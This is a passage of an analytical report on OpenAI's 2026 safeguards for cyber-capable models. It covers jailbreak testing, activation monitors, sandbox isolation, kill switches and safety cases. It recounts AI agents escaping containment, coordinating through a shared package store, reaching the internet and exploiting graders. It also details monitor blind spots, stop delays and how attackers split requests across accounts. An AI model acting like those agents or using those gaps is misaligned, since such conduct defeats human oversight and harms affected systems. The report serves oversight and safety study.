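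OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that its monitoring could still catch people who used them, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. The argument is fairly persuasive for long attacks, which give the monitors many chances to detect them, but less so for an attacker who splits a campaign into small, harmless-looking requests, a risk that OpenAI described as under-studied.

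### The gap in misalignment safeguards

OpenAI had much less in place against a misaligned model. It had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex for five months, but not in real time. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would require. As in the dispute with the Midas Project, OpenAI argued that the duty applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy.

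Another part of the framework gives this reading some support. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI lists a misalignment safeguards report as a response for models that are also High or Critical in a tracked category. But the company had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It applied the misuse safeguards as a precaution when it could not rule out High cyber capability, but went ahead without the misalignment safeguards when it could not properly measure autonomy.

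### What GPT-5.6 Sol added

OpenAI soon extended the High cyber safeguards beyond its coding models. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose model to have them, released in March, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that they were added to the faster "Instant" line in May.

OpenAI made a more substantial change with the GPT-5.6 models, Sol (the most capable) and the cheaper Terra and Luna. It previewed them on 26 June to a small group of partners, limited at the US government's request, and made them widely available in July. For Sol and Terra, it added classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. Certain patterns in these numbers suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful.

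OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes. If one detects a worrying pattern, the system pauses the output while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation and either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Unlike checking a finished answer, this lets the system step in before the user has the dangerous part. An attacker may also find it harder to disguise a model's activations than the wording of a request. However, activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one. It uses the pause only in higher-risk cases.

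Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. Some of the blocked activity was legitimate work, so OpenAI let users retry their requests on a less capable model. The tenfold increase does not measure the monitors' accuracy. On a difficult set of examples, the monitoring system as a whole caught 80.6% of the cyber content it should have flagged.

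OpenAI also made its jailbreak tests more realistic. A serious cyber attack takes a model dozens or hundreds of steps, so a jailbreak is of limited use if it works only once or makes the model worse at hacking. OpenAI measured how many tasks on CyberGym, a cyber benchmark, an attacker could complete using a jailbreak. It used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks automatically. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and never succeeded after further fixes.

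That final zero applies to one attack. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own tests, often within hours, and they did not seem to weaken the model's hacking ability. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expected further testing to find more like them. Unlike real attackers, the testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Even so, the High standard evidently required OpenAI only to conclude that the remaining risk was small enough, not to keep out expert attackers.

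By this time, trusted access had become part of a larger programme, Daybreak. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the system's cyber blocks from GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defenders, although the model can still refuse requests. Daybreak Red gives vetted researchers models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to OpenAI, users with trusted access are still subject to monitoring, which matters more once the blocks are removed.

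### GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna

On 22 September, three weeks after announcing that Astra was Critical, OpenAI introduced two cheaper models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It used the same types of data and training for them as for Astra, but treated both as High. It gave them the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna instead of the stronger set it had built for Astra. Models in the same family can therefore have different levels, depending on their capabilities.

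| Test | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (older browser flaws) | 43.4% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Replacement set (browser flaws from June to August 2026) | 0% | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws in browser engines) | 34.2% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

Astra is far ahead of GPT-6 Sol on the newer flaws and on Sandbox Bench. Their ExploitBench scores are fairly close, but partial credit and possible contamination make those scores a poor measure of the gap.

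OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group placed both smaller models below Critical after automated tests. GPT-6 Sol was no clear advance on GPT-5.6 Sol, which outsiders had already tested. Its best scores on SEC-Bench Pro and ExploitGym were lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol produced much more output on each task. The comparison supports GPT-6 Sol's placement, since low scores alone would be weak evidence for a model unlike any before it.

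GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had the same safeguards around them as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the models themselves were harder to jailbreak. OpenAI tested them without those safeguards, using cyber prompts designed to jailbreak its earlier models. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 87.5%, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.5% for Astra. GPT-6 Luna's score may overstate its resistance to jailbreaks, because it also tends to refuse legitimate requests.

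Another test shows a weakness in tying safeguards to capability. OpenAI let models discover a message board apparently used by other agents, a situation much like the one in July. GPT-6 Sol took a specified unauthorised action in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, compared with 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Astra. The model with the lighter safeguards was thus more likely to take the unauthorised action.

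OpenAI can reasonably reply that a less capable model would do less damage. That is true for breaking out of a strong sandbox, which GPT-6 Sol mostly fails to do. The argument is weaker for attacks like those in Anthropic's tests, which needed only weak passwords and other basic security flaws.

### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind had to respond to a cyber warning before OpenAI made its first High designation. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that family of models, states that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level. The company thought a revised model might reach that level within a few months, so it sped up its work on mitigations and began putting a response plan in place.

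Google responded to its alert by preparing mitigations, whereas OpenAI, uncertain about GPT-5.3-Codex, applied its misuse safeguards at once. The responses differed partly because Google's alert threshold is only an early warning, while OpenAI's model had passed every test the company used to screen for High. Google's approach spares security professionals blocks and identity checks that may not yet be necessary, but it works only if the mitigations are ready before the more capable model is.

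## What changes in training at the Critical cyber level

OpenAI had no safeguards ready for the Critical level when Astra's test results came in. An appendix to its framework sets out standards for High but not for Critical, so the company had to work out its requirements in August 2026, while still developing the model they would apply to. It was also repairing its research systems after the Hugging Face incident. Either the test results or the incident would have justified most of the changes it made, and OpenAI has often explained them together.

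The distinction between the two causes still matters, because a safeguard that follows from the Critical finding should apply to every later model at that level, while one that follows from the incident is a repair that a company whose models had never broken out might not think to make. The clearest account of the order of events is in Astra's system card. After the incident, OpenAI put strict controls on training and evaluation. Soon afterwards, when it determined that Astra might be Critical, it strengthened the controls on its more capable models again.

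### The pauses

OpenAI never announced a complete halt to training. It stopped different kinds of work at different times:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the July incident | Stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload separately |
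| For two weeks after the incident | Stopped RL on its latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training |
| 7 August | Stopped any Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements |
| 18 August | Still holding its largest planned RL run and many Astra workloads, while smaller training runs and tests continued |
| 28 August | Restarted the large RL run |
| 1 September | Still holding some smaller experimental runs |
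| 20 September to 1 October | Stopped training and testing its most capable models after a new incident |

The two-week pause is the hardest measure to attribute to a cause. On 18 August, OpenAI introduced it after describing both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connected the pause to the incident, and so did OpenAI on 1 September, when it said it had used the two weeks to harden its training infrastructure. The incident was probably the main cause, because the September explanation is more specific.

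The stop on 7 August clearly followed from OpenAI's possible Critical finding the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber concerns.

Both causes contributed to the delay of the largest run. OpenAI wanted a safer training environment and more evidence from its smaller runs that its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend and accept human oversight. The larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, which explains how OpenAI could release Astra on 3 September, only six days after restarting the large run. It was sensible for the longest delay to fall on Astra's successors, because a long RL run can produce a model considerably more capable than any the company has tested,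 and the training environment has to contain that model too.

### Isolating workloads and networks

OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs code written by a model, and for software that a model could compromise through its output. For example, a program that scores a model's answers has to read them, so a model could write an answer that exploits a flaw in the program, even without permission to run anything. Astra's browser exploit in OpenAI's tests worked similarly, taking effect when the browser opened a web page file.

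The second layer is the network. OpenAI designed its new controls so that a model that compromises one workload, or a service that supports it, still cannot reach the internet or the company's other internal networks. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of two independent barriers, it gets through both about one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). But if both barriers depend on the same service, a single flaw there may open both, which would raise the chance back to one in ten.

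The July agents had found such a service in Artifactory, the internal store of software packages, and used it as a message board and to reach the internet. OpenAI has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that a person or program holds even when no task needs them. It is also improving its collection of security logs and continuously using its own models to attack the boundaries.

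These controls were mostly a response to the incident, since they correct weaknesses that the agents had exploited. The Critical finding determined which workloads got the strictest version. OpenAI requires it for workloads that involve Astra or models built for cyber work, and for all other cyber-related workloads. Covering those other workloads matters because a less capable model can also do damage during a hacking test, as the incidents at Anthropic and Google showed.

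On 7 August, OpenAI also said it would recommend security controls to the outside organisations that run higher-risk tests on its models. Meta's model got online because a contractor tested it on a badly configured network, where a developer's own sandbox offers no protection.

### Encrypting checkpoints and restricting access

OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened the controls on who could use them. Encryption makes a stolen checkpoint useless without the key. It protects a running model less, because the chips need the decrypted weights, so OpenAI must also limit which people and programs can obtain the key or reach the machines running the model.

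This change protects mainly against thieves and malicious employees, and it follows more directly from the Critical finding than from the incident. OpenAI already required security controls for High models, but the theft of Astra would do more harm, since a thief could remove its refusals and then use it to find zero-days in software that millions of people rely on. The incident was a further reason for the change, because agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters in July, and the company could no longer assume that anyone trying to reach its weights would be human.

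### Monitoring all use of tools

Before the incident, OpenAI did not monitor every test or experiment in which a model had tools. To close this gap, it first required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to all inference by Astra with tools. Inference means running a model to produce output, so the second rule also covers work outside training runs and formal tests, such as a researcher asking Astra to analyse data with a command line.

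The first step follows from the incident, since the July tests were not monitored. OpenAI gives the Critical finding as its reason for the second.

The monitoring works in stages. Small classifiers read the model's activations for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. This saves computation because the larger investigators examine only what the classifiers flag. OpenAI requires both containment and monitoring because it considers neither reliable enough by itself.

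Even so, the monitoring takes a lot of compute. At OpenAI's estimate of about 20%, monitoring 10,000 GPU-hours of inference (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) takes about 2,000 more. A team with only 10,000 GPU-hours in total can use about 8,300 for the work itself and needs the other 1,700 for the monitors.

The percentage for a whole training run should be lower, because the 20% applies only to the computation the model uses to attempt tasks in RL, not to the weight updates that follow. If the attempts took up 60% of a run's computation, monitoring would add about 12% to the total (0.6 × 20%). OpenAI cautions that the 20% figure varies a lot between workloads. Monitoring would still take a lot of computation on every run at a company that is usually short of chips, and OpenAI would have an obvious reason to reduce it if the monitors went a year without finding anything serious.

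### How quickly OpenAI can stop a model

In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system identified a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected them to pause the activity unless they could conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A model could therefore continue for about an hour after the system detected the problem, in addition to any delay before detection.

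An hour would have been soon enough in July, when the agents were online for days before they broke into Hugging Face. It could be much too long if a model already has a working exploit, because other agents can copy the method almost immediately.

The more important change is in the second half hour. After an alert in June, staff let an ExploitGym run continue. Under the August rule, they would first have had to prove that the alert was false. Staff who are unsure should now pause the work.

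OpenAI's next incident, on 20 September, tested this arrangement. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's later safeguards, says that an agent managed to send a question to an external chatbot during a training task that involved searching for information. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work about two and a half hours after that.

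So the automated part was twice as fast as its target, while the people took much longer than 30 minutes. Perhaps they thought for a while that the alert was a false alarm, or the system had not given it the highest priority. But a model contacting the internet from an environment meant to prevent this seems a clear boundary breach. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added blocks at two independent layers.

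By 18 November, OpenAI no longer relied on people for this kind of case. If the monitors detect that a model in the research environment has reached the internet, the system automatically pages the security team and stops the work. OpenAI had also built Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates to 9 November. According to 日本時事新聞, Control Room cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The cutoff happens in the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research also stop producing output.

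The 35 seconds and the August hour measure different things. The hour included the time to raise an alert and decide what to do, while the 35 seconds start when a person or program gives the order. A fairer comparison applies the new system to the September case. With detection after 15 minutes and an automatic stop, the agent would have had less than 16 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours.

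A 35-second delay matters more when many agents work together. OpenAI has used as many as 10,000 on one mathematical problem. In an hour, a group of that size does 10,000 agent-hours of work, more than a year of continuous work by one agent. In 35 seconds, it does about 97 agent-hours (10,000 × 35 ÷ 3,600). This is a great improvement, but 97 hours is still considerably longer than Astra needed to break out of a browser. OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache that temporarily stores the permissions that let models run, and is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

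The automatic stop has a narrow trigger. A model may delete files inside the research environment, or interfere with another team's experiment, without accessing the internet. In those cases, OpenAI still needs someone to respond to the alert, and being able to stop the run quickly doesn't help if that person lets it continue.

### Alignment training and tests before internal use

Isolation and monitoring limit what a badly behaved model can do. To make bad behaviour less likely, OpenAI also changed how it trains its most capable models. It said it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning. It improved its reward models, which score other models' behaviour during training, to discourage unsafe actions across more kinds of task. It also trained models to be more honest about what they had done and to exploit fewer weaknesses in graders and tools.

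The incident more likely prompted these changes, because OpenAI had found that an earlier training run sometimes rewarded agents for the behaviour that later caused the trouble. A stronger sandbox does not fix training that rewards a model for getting around obstacles, because the sandbox is another obstacle to get around.

Before OpenAI's staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass new alignment tests that OpenAI calls "blocking" because a failure prevents internal use. By November, the company required two kinds of tests before any frontier model left the research environment. Some look for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of staff using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and measure how the new model would have behaved. In one such simulation, based on more than 54,000 internal tasks, monitors flagged Astra for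 serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Half as often is encouraging, but the comparison is with a model that had taken part in the July attack. OpenAI did not give a pass mark for the blocking tests in its account of Astra's internal deployment, so readers know that a test could delay internal use but not how badly a model would have to behave to cause a delay.

OpenAI then restricted Astra's internal deployment for an initial period before making it more broadly available to staff. This guards against problems that the tests miss. A model may behave well in thousands of replayed tasks but do something new when it has a real repository, a real deadline and access to colleagues' messages. If that happens while there are fewer users, OpenAI has fewer sessions to investigate and less damage to repair.

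OpenAI lists both safeguards among its measures for Astra, so it presents them as part of its response to the model's capability. But their design draws partly on an earlier event. Before it had any reason to think that Astra was Critical, OpenAI had withdrawn a long-running model from its staff, written new tests and restored limited access. It followed much the same sequence with Astra, but this time the tests came first.

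### From emergency measures to a standing condition

Most of the August requirements depended on facts about one model, Astra. If Astra had scored a little lower, OpenAI might have kept the repairs it made after the incident and dropped the rest. In September and November, OpenAI described a system that would apply to later models whatever their test results.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before *continuing* any frontier RL run. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI describes this as something to work towards, because each new level of capability can bring unanticipated behaviour.

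*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese summary of OpenAI's guidelines, lists three areas that a safety case for a training run has to cover. The first is alignment training. Staff and automated agents check the training data, fix tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and watch for signs that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The second is containment of the run, which covers the sandbox and the research infrastructure around it. The third is monitoring, which should catch known types of misalignment and have fixed deadlines for responding to urgent alerts. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what agents did in training, tests and internal use, so that investigators can reconstruct incidents.

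Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier, wants to continue an RL run. Its staff argue that they have removed the tasks that reward trespassing, that the sandbox has withstood two weeks of attacks, and that the monitors caught a planted escape in all twelve rehearsals. Under the guidelines, another member of the team must then write a dissent report, looking for flaws in this argument and estimating the risk independently. The dissenter points out that the attacks on the sandbox used last month's checkpoint and that the current one is much better at hacking. The team has to answer this, perhaps by repeating the attacks with the new checkpoint.

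Under the guidelines, several senior leaders then review the case, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run. This is stricter than the Preparedness Framework, which requires only one approval at the top to go ahead.

All the reviewers work for OpenAI, and at least one of them is likely to want the run to succeed. The guidelines partly address this by making the senior leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but it could also make them reluctant to discover an incident. The dissent report helps counter these incentives, as do the requirements that internal oversight bodies see the safety case and that auditors get enough access to check its claims.

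A safety case can also stop being valid. If someone discovered a flaw in the software that isolates Alder's sandbox, the two weeks of successful resistance would no longer prove much. OpenAI wants developers to have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on a failed claim. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) mentions a related requirement to track where a model's output goes, so that if the model turns out to be misaligned, the company can find and remove the effects, for instance on other models it trained with that output.

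The word "continuing" is important because a model changes during an RL run, so a safety case that is convincing on the first day may be out of date after a month. A developer would need either to renew the case as the model improved or to explain at the start why the safeguards would hold for any model the run could plausibly produce. The second is much harder, and Astra's rapid improvement over its predecessor is a reason to doubt that many developers could do it.

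### Three stages in November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers training as part of a three-stage sequence of research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review, which also assesses the safeguards, before it moves to the next stage.

In the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. During training, a sandbox limits each frontier model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the work from the host computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster cuts it off from the internet. Groups of OpenAI's strongest models regularly try to break through these barriers, and the company monitors all inference by frontier models.

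OpenAI gives three reasons for being so strict when no customers are involved. The models may not yet have had all their safety training. Researchers sometimes use them on a larger scale than any product does, as with the 10,000 agents. And a training run involves an enormous number of actions that nobody reviews individually.

When staff start using a model for their ordinary work, it leaves this environment and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI rightly regards this as a major change in risk, because most of the containment used during research is gone. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, on the kinds of misuse classifiers it uses for the public, and on monitoring, now with a particular focus on data leaving the company. By default, staff who use Codex must also have auto-review on, which checks potentially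 dangerous actions.

A failed alignment test therefore matters most at internal deployment. If a model tries to get around restrictions, researchers can study it in a sandbox, but it would be reckless to connect it to the next model's source code.

Together, the two documents reverse the Preparedness Framework's order. Under the framework, OpenAI protects a model's development after establishing that the model is Critical or forecasting that it will be. Under the later system, every frontier run starts with containment and monitoring and needs a safety case to continue, and every model needs a review before staff can use it outside the research environment. This would largely close the gap exposed by the July incident, in which it was dangerous to run the tests that might have revealed a dangerous model. OpenAI would no longer need a capability finding to apply safeguards, though one could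 still make them stricter.

The system is not yet fully settled. In September, OpenAI wrote that documentation *should* be required and that it was working on a framework to codify its practices. The company was reportedly already applying the recommendations internally and expected them to change. Until OpenAI writes them into a framework, it can reverse them without breaking a published rule.

### Whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development

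The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical cyber model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected, but not promised, to update the framework before any model reached that level. It placed Astra there without having made the update, so it had to specify the standard elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal compliance, does not settle what the standard is, because it defers to the Preparedness Framework on the company's own approach.

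OpenAI has a reasonable case that it complied. It concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and by the next day it had published a list of controls and begun to pause the Astra work that fell short of them. It gave more detail on 18 August and did not restart the large RL run until the new requirements were in place. The rule does not require OpenAI to put the standard in the framework or to publish every detail, some of which would help attackers.

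OpenAI could add that the rule had not formally taken effect, since it did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September and so was acting early in August. This defence is weaker, because the framework also requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical. Saying that it can't rule out Critical capability, and tightening security overnight, comes very close to making such a forecast.

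The argument that OpenAI did not comply begins with the word "halt". OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its requirements but continued some Astra training and testing. On 7 August it was still putting the stricter security controls in place, and on 18 August it said it had "defined and started implementing" its requirements over the preceding weeks. It was therefore writing the standard while developing the model, although the rule appears to require the standard to come first.

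A list of controls may also not be a standard. To meet a standard, a company needs to know how strong each control must be and how to tell when it has failed. A few of OpenAI's requirements are this specific. Engineers can check whether a single compromise gives a model access to the internet, and whether an alert arrives within 30 minutes. Other requirements are too vague to check, since "enhanced" access controls could mean almost anything and "stronger evidence" of alignment doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

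A complete halt would have created a problem that the framework does not discuss. OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out whether it was really Critical and to test whether the new sandboxes could contain it. If those tests count as development, the company could never have finished writing a standard based on evidence. This is an argument for allowing tests in a secure environment, but not for further training, which could make the model more dangerous before the standard exists.

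OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of its rule better than the wording. It stopped the work it considered least safe and held back the run most likely to produce a more dangerous model. On a strict reading, it should also have stopped the remaining Astra training until it had finished specifying the standard, and there is no sign that it did so. On a permissive reading, a list written overnight is enough and OpenAI complied, but the rule would then constrain developers very little, since any of them could write such a list and continue training.

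Besides specifying a standard, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm during development. On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards met this test for *release*. For development, it said the safeguards had to prevent misuse and quickly detect and contain misaligned actions, and it described the steps it had taken. A public statement that the training environment had passed the same test, with the evidence, would have been more useful than another list of controls.

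### What Anthropic requires

Anthropic's policy has no equivalent rule for its Mythos models, which are its most cyber-capable. Because the policy has no cyber threshold, the company would not have to pause training or strengthen its sandboxes just because a model found zero-days in every major browser. Its remaining promises to delay development concern automated AI research.

In practice, the two companies' safeguards overlap a good deal, since Anthropic also uses monitoring, sandboxes and a review before internal deployment. Anthropic restricted access to its weights in the spring and paused its cyber tests after its own incidents. Much like OpenAI, it was responding to cyber capability or to the harm it had caused, but it made these choices as separate management decisions.

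OpenAI's rule is better in one respect, because it makes hacking ability itself a reason to stop and check the training environment. But in August, much of the benefit came from decisions the rule did not dictate, such as which runs to hold and for how long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to accept that such decisions matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will restrain it, by choice or under an obligation, once there are signs of trouble. Anthropic's own policy leaves that decision to the company when a model's only alarming skill is hacking.

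## What changes in release at the Critical cyber level

OpenAI began giving outsiders access to Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability. A limited group of organisations got it first, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. OpenAI relies heavily on isolation during training, but after release it cannot cut customers' computers off from the internet, and some customers will want to do harm.

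OpenAI planned for both misuse and misaligned action. Its misuse scenarios included an exploit that spreads by itself across a widely used system, an attack on industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it assessed how much Astra would reduce the skill, time and money an attacker needs. It then added to the refusals, filters and account checks it already had for High models.

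### Stronger refusals and stricter treatment of risky accounts

OpenAI put most of its new safeguard work for GPT-5.6 into the filters around the model, but for Astra it put more into the model itself. It trained Astra to withstand jailbreaks written by other models, and used simulated cyber tasks to teach it to act safely as well as answer safely. An agent that refuses a direct request for an exploit might still build one as a step in a long task.

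Without its filters, Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's adversarial cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra because the requests targeted earlier models. But half of them came from an attacker model that OpenAI had excluded from training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise those attacks.

Results on less adversarial material are mixed. In cyber conversations drawn from real use, Astra's average safety score was 0.970 out of 1, slightly below Sol's 0.983. On the most realistic agent tasks, Astra scored higher, at 0.997 to Sol's 0.985. The new training evidently made Astra much harder to trick, but not safer in every setting.

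OpenAI also trained a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it judges to be higher risk. Astra normally helps with many dual-use requests, but it refuses most of them when this boundary is on. OpenAI can therefore restrict a user who looks suspicious but has not clearly broken a rule. However, an honest security researcher can look just as suspicious and would then lose much of the model's help.

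OpenAI also lets its monitors take earlier conversations into account for high-risk users. Suppose someone asks on Monday how a program reads a certain file, on Tuesday for a tool that generates damaged files, and on Thursday why one of those files made the program crash. A programmer might ask any of these questions, so a monitor that saw only one conversation would have no reason to flag it. Together, the requests look more like the search for an exploit. The change addresses a known weakness, since OpenAI had described spreading an attack across conversations as an under-studied tactic in February. However, a patient attacker whose requests all look innocent may never be classified as high-risk, and one with several accounts can divide the requests among them.

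### What a 91.5% refusal rate achieves

A refusal rate measures single attempts, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt on Astra has an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). On Sol, which refuses 59% of attempts, that chance would be more than 99%, and reaching the same odds on Astra would take about 60 attempts. Astra's improvement over Sol is large, but refusals alone would not make a Critical model safe to release.

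The 59% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are related. If Astra refuses because it detects a request's purpose, nine rewordings may fail for the same reason, and the attacker's true chance of success would be below 59%. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than 59%. OpenAI tested Astra against attackers that adapted over several turns, and counted it as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, though OpenAI calls the test particularly hard to pass when the attacker has many attempts.

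The harm from one successful jailbreak also varies. A single unsafe answer is rarely a complete attack, but a universal jailbreak works again at the next step, and whoever finds it can share it with others.

The other layers reduce these odds. If filters stopped 80% of the unsafe answers that got past Astra's refusals, each attempt would have a 1.7% chance of success (0.085 × 0.2), and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 16%. Failed attempts are also evidence, so someone who keeps asking for an exploit may be moved behind the stricter boundary, or banned, before the tenth attempt.

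This calculation again assumes independence, this time between the layers. A request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter. In biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers to make such shared failures less likely.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra's successor before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the biological classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused one set of dangerous requests, unlike the earlier models SecureBio had tested in this way. Versions with the full production safeguards always refused these requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. SecureBio found the fault in the model's own refusals before release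 only because OpenAI let it test the model separately from the classifiers.

### Attempts to break Astra's safeguards

OpenAI also tested Astra with all its safeguards on by replaying old jailbreaks, varying them systematically and searching automatically for new ones. The old cyber jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploits on ExploitBench, the browser benchmark on which Astra otherwise scored 100%. The automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and kept testing.

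One part of this automated work used about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to nearly 23 years on a single chip. That counts only the computation used by the models under attack, not by the attackers. OpenAI had reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6, but its attackers had since become more efficient, so the smaller figure doesn't necessarily mean a weaker test. Computation measures effort rather than safety, so it would be more useful to know how long the search took to find each new jailbreak and whether that time was increasing.

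Four private red-teaming firms also looked for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's severity criteria. A jailbreak first had to unlock enough of the behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then measured how much it weakened Astra's hacking ability. The second criterion is sensible because a jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if the model can no longer finish an exploit. The first could exclude a narrow jailbreak that gives a skilled attacker the one step they were missing, although OpenAI says it also tracks failures like that.

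The firms had better access than a customer, since OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own testers, who could also read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find jailbreaks. The firms' result is therefore good evidence that Astra is hard for outsiders to jailbreak, but poor evidence that no serious jailbreak exists. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind and aims to make them hard to find.

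The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6. The Astra system card includes the institute's results on the model's alignment and how easily others can monitor it, but none on its safeguards against misuse. This is a significant gap because the institute had the best record of defeating OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and repeating its earlier tests would have given the clearest comparison with GPT-5.6.

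### The monitor for misaligned actions

Suppose a customer asks Astra to fix a failing test, and Astra finds a colleague's password and uses it to change a live database. The customer has done nothing wrong, so a misuse filter may have nothing to detect. OpenAI therefore released Astra with a monitor, like the one it uses internally, that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions.

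When the monitor detects something serious, it can pause or end the customer's task. In some products, the user can read an explanation and decide whether to continue, with the monitor still running. If a task running through the API is stopped, it cannot resume. Asking the user makes sense when the danger is to the user's own files, but less sense when the agent is breaking into someone else's system, because the victim has no say and the user may be happy with the result.

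OpenAI acknowledges several gaps in the monitoring. The monitor works alongside the agent instead of approving each action first, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It may also miss harmful actions. It does not cover one interface, but this probably matters little because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there, which makes an agent much less capable. For certain requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot connect the requests into a full sequence or automatically stop the work. The inability to connect requests is more worrying than the uncovered interface, because each step in a harmful sequence may look acceptable alone.

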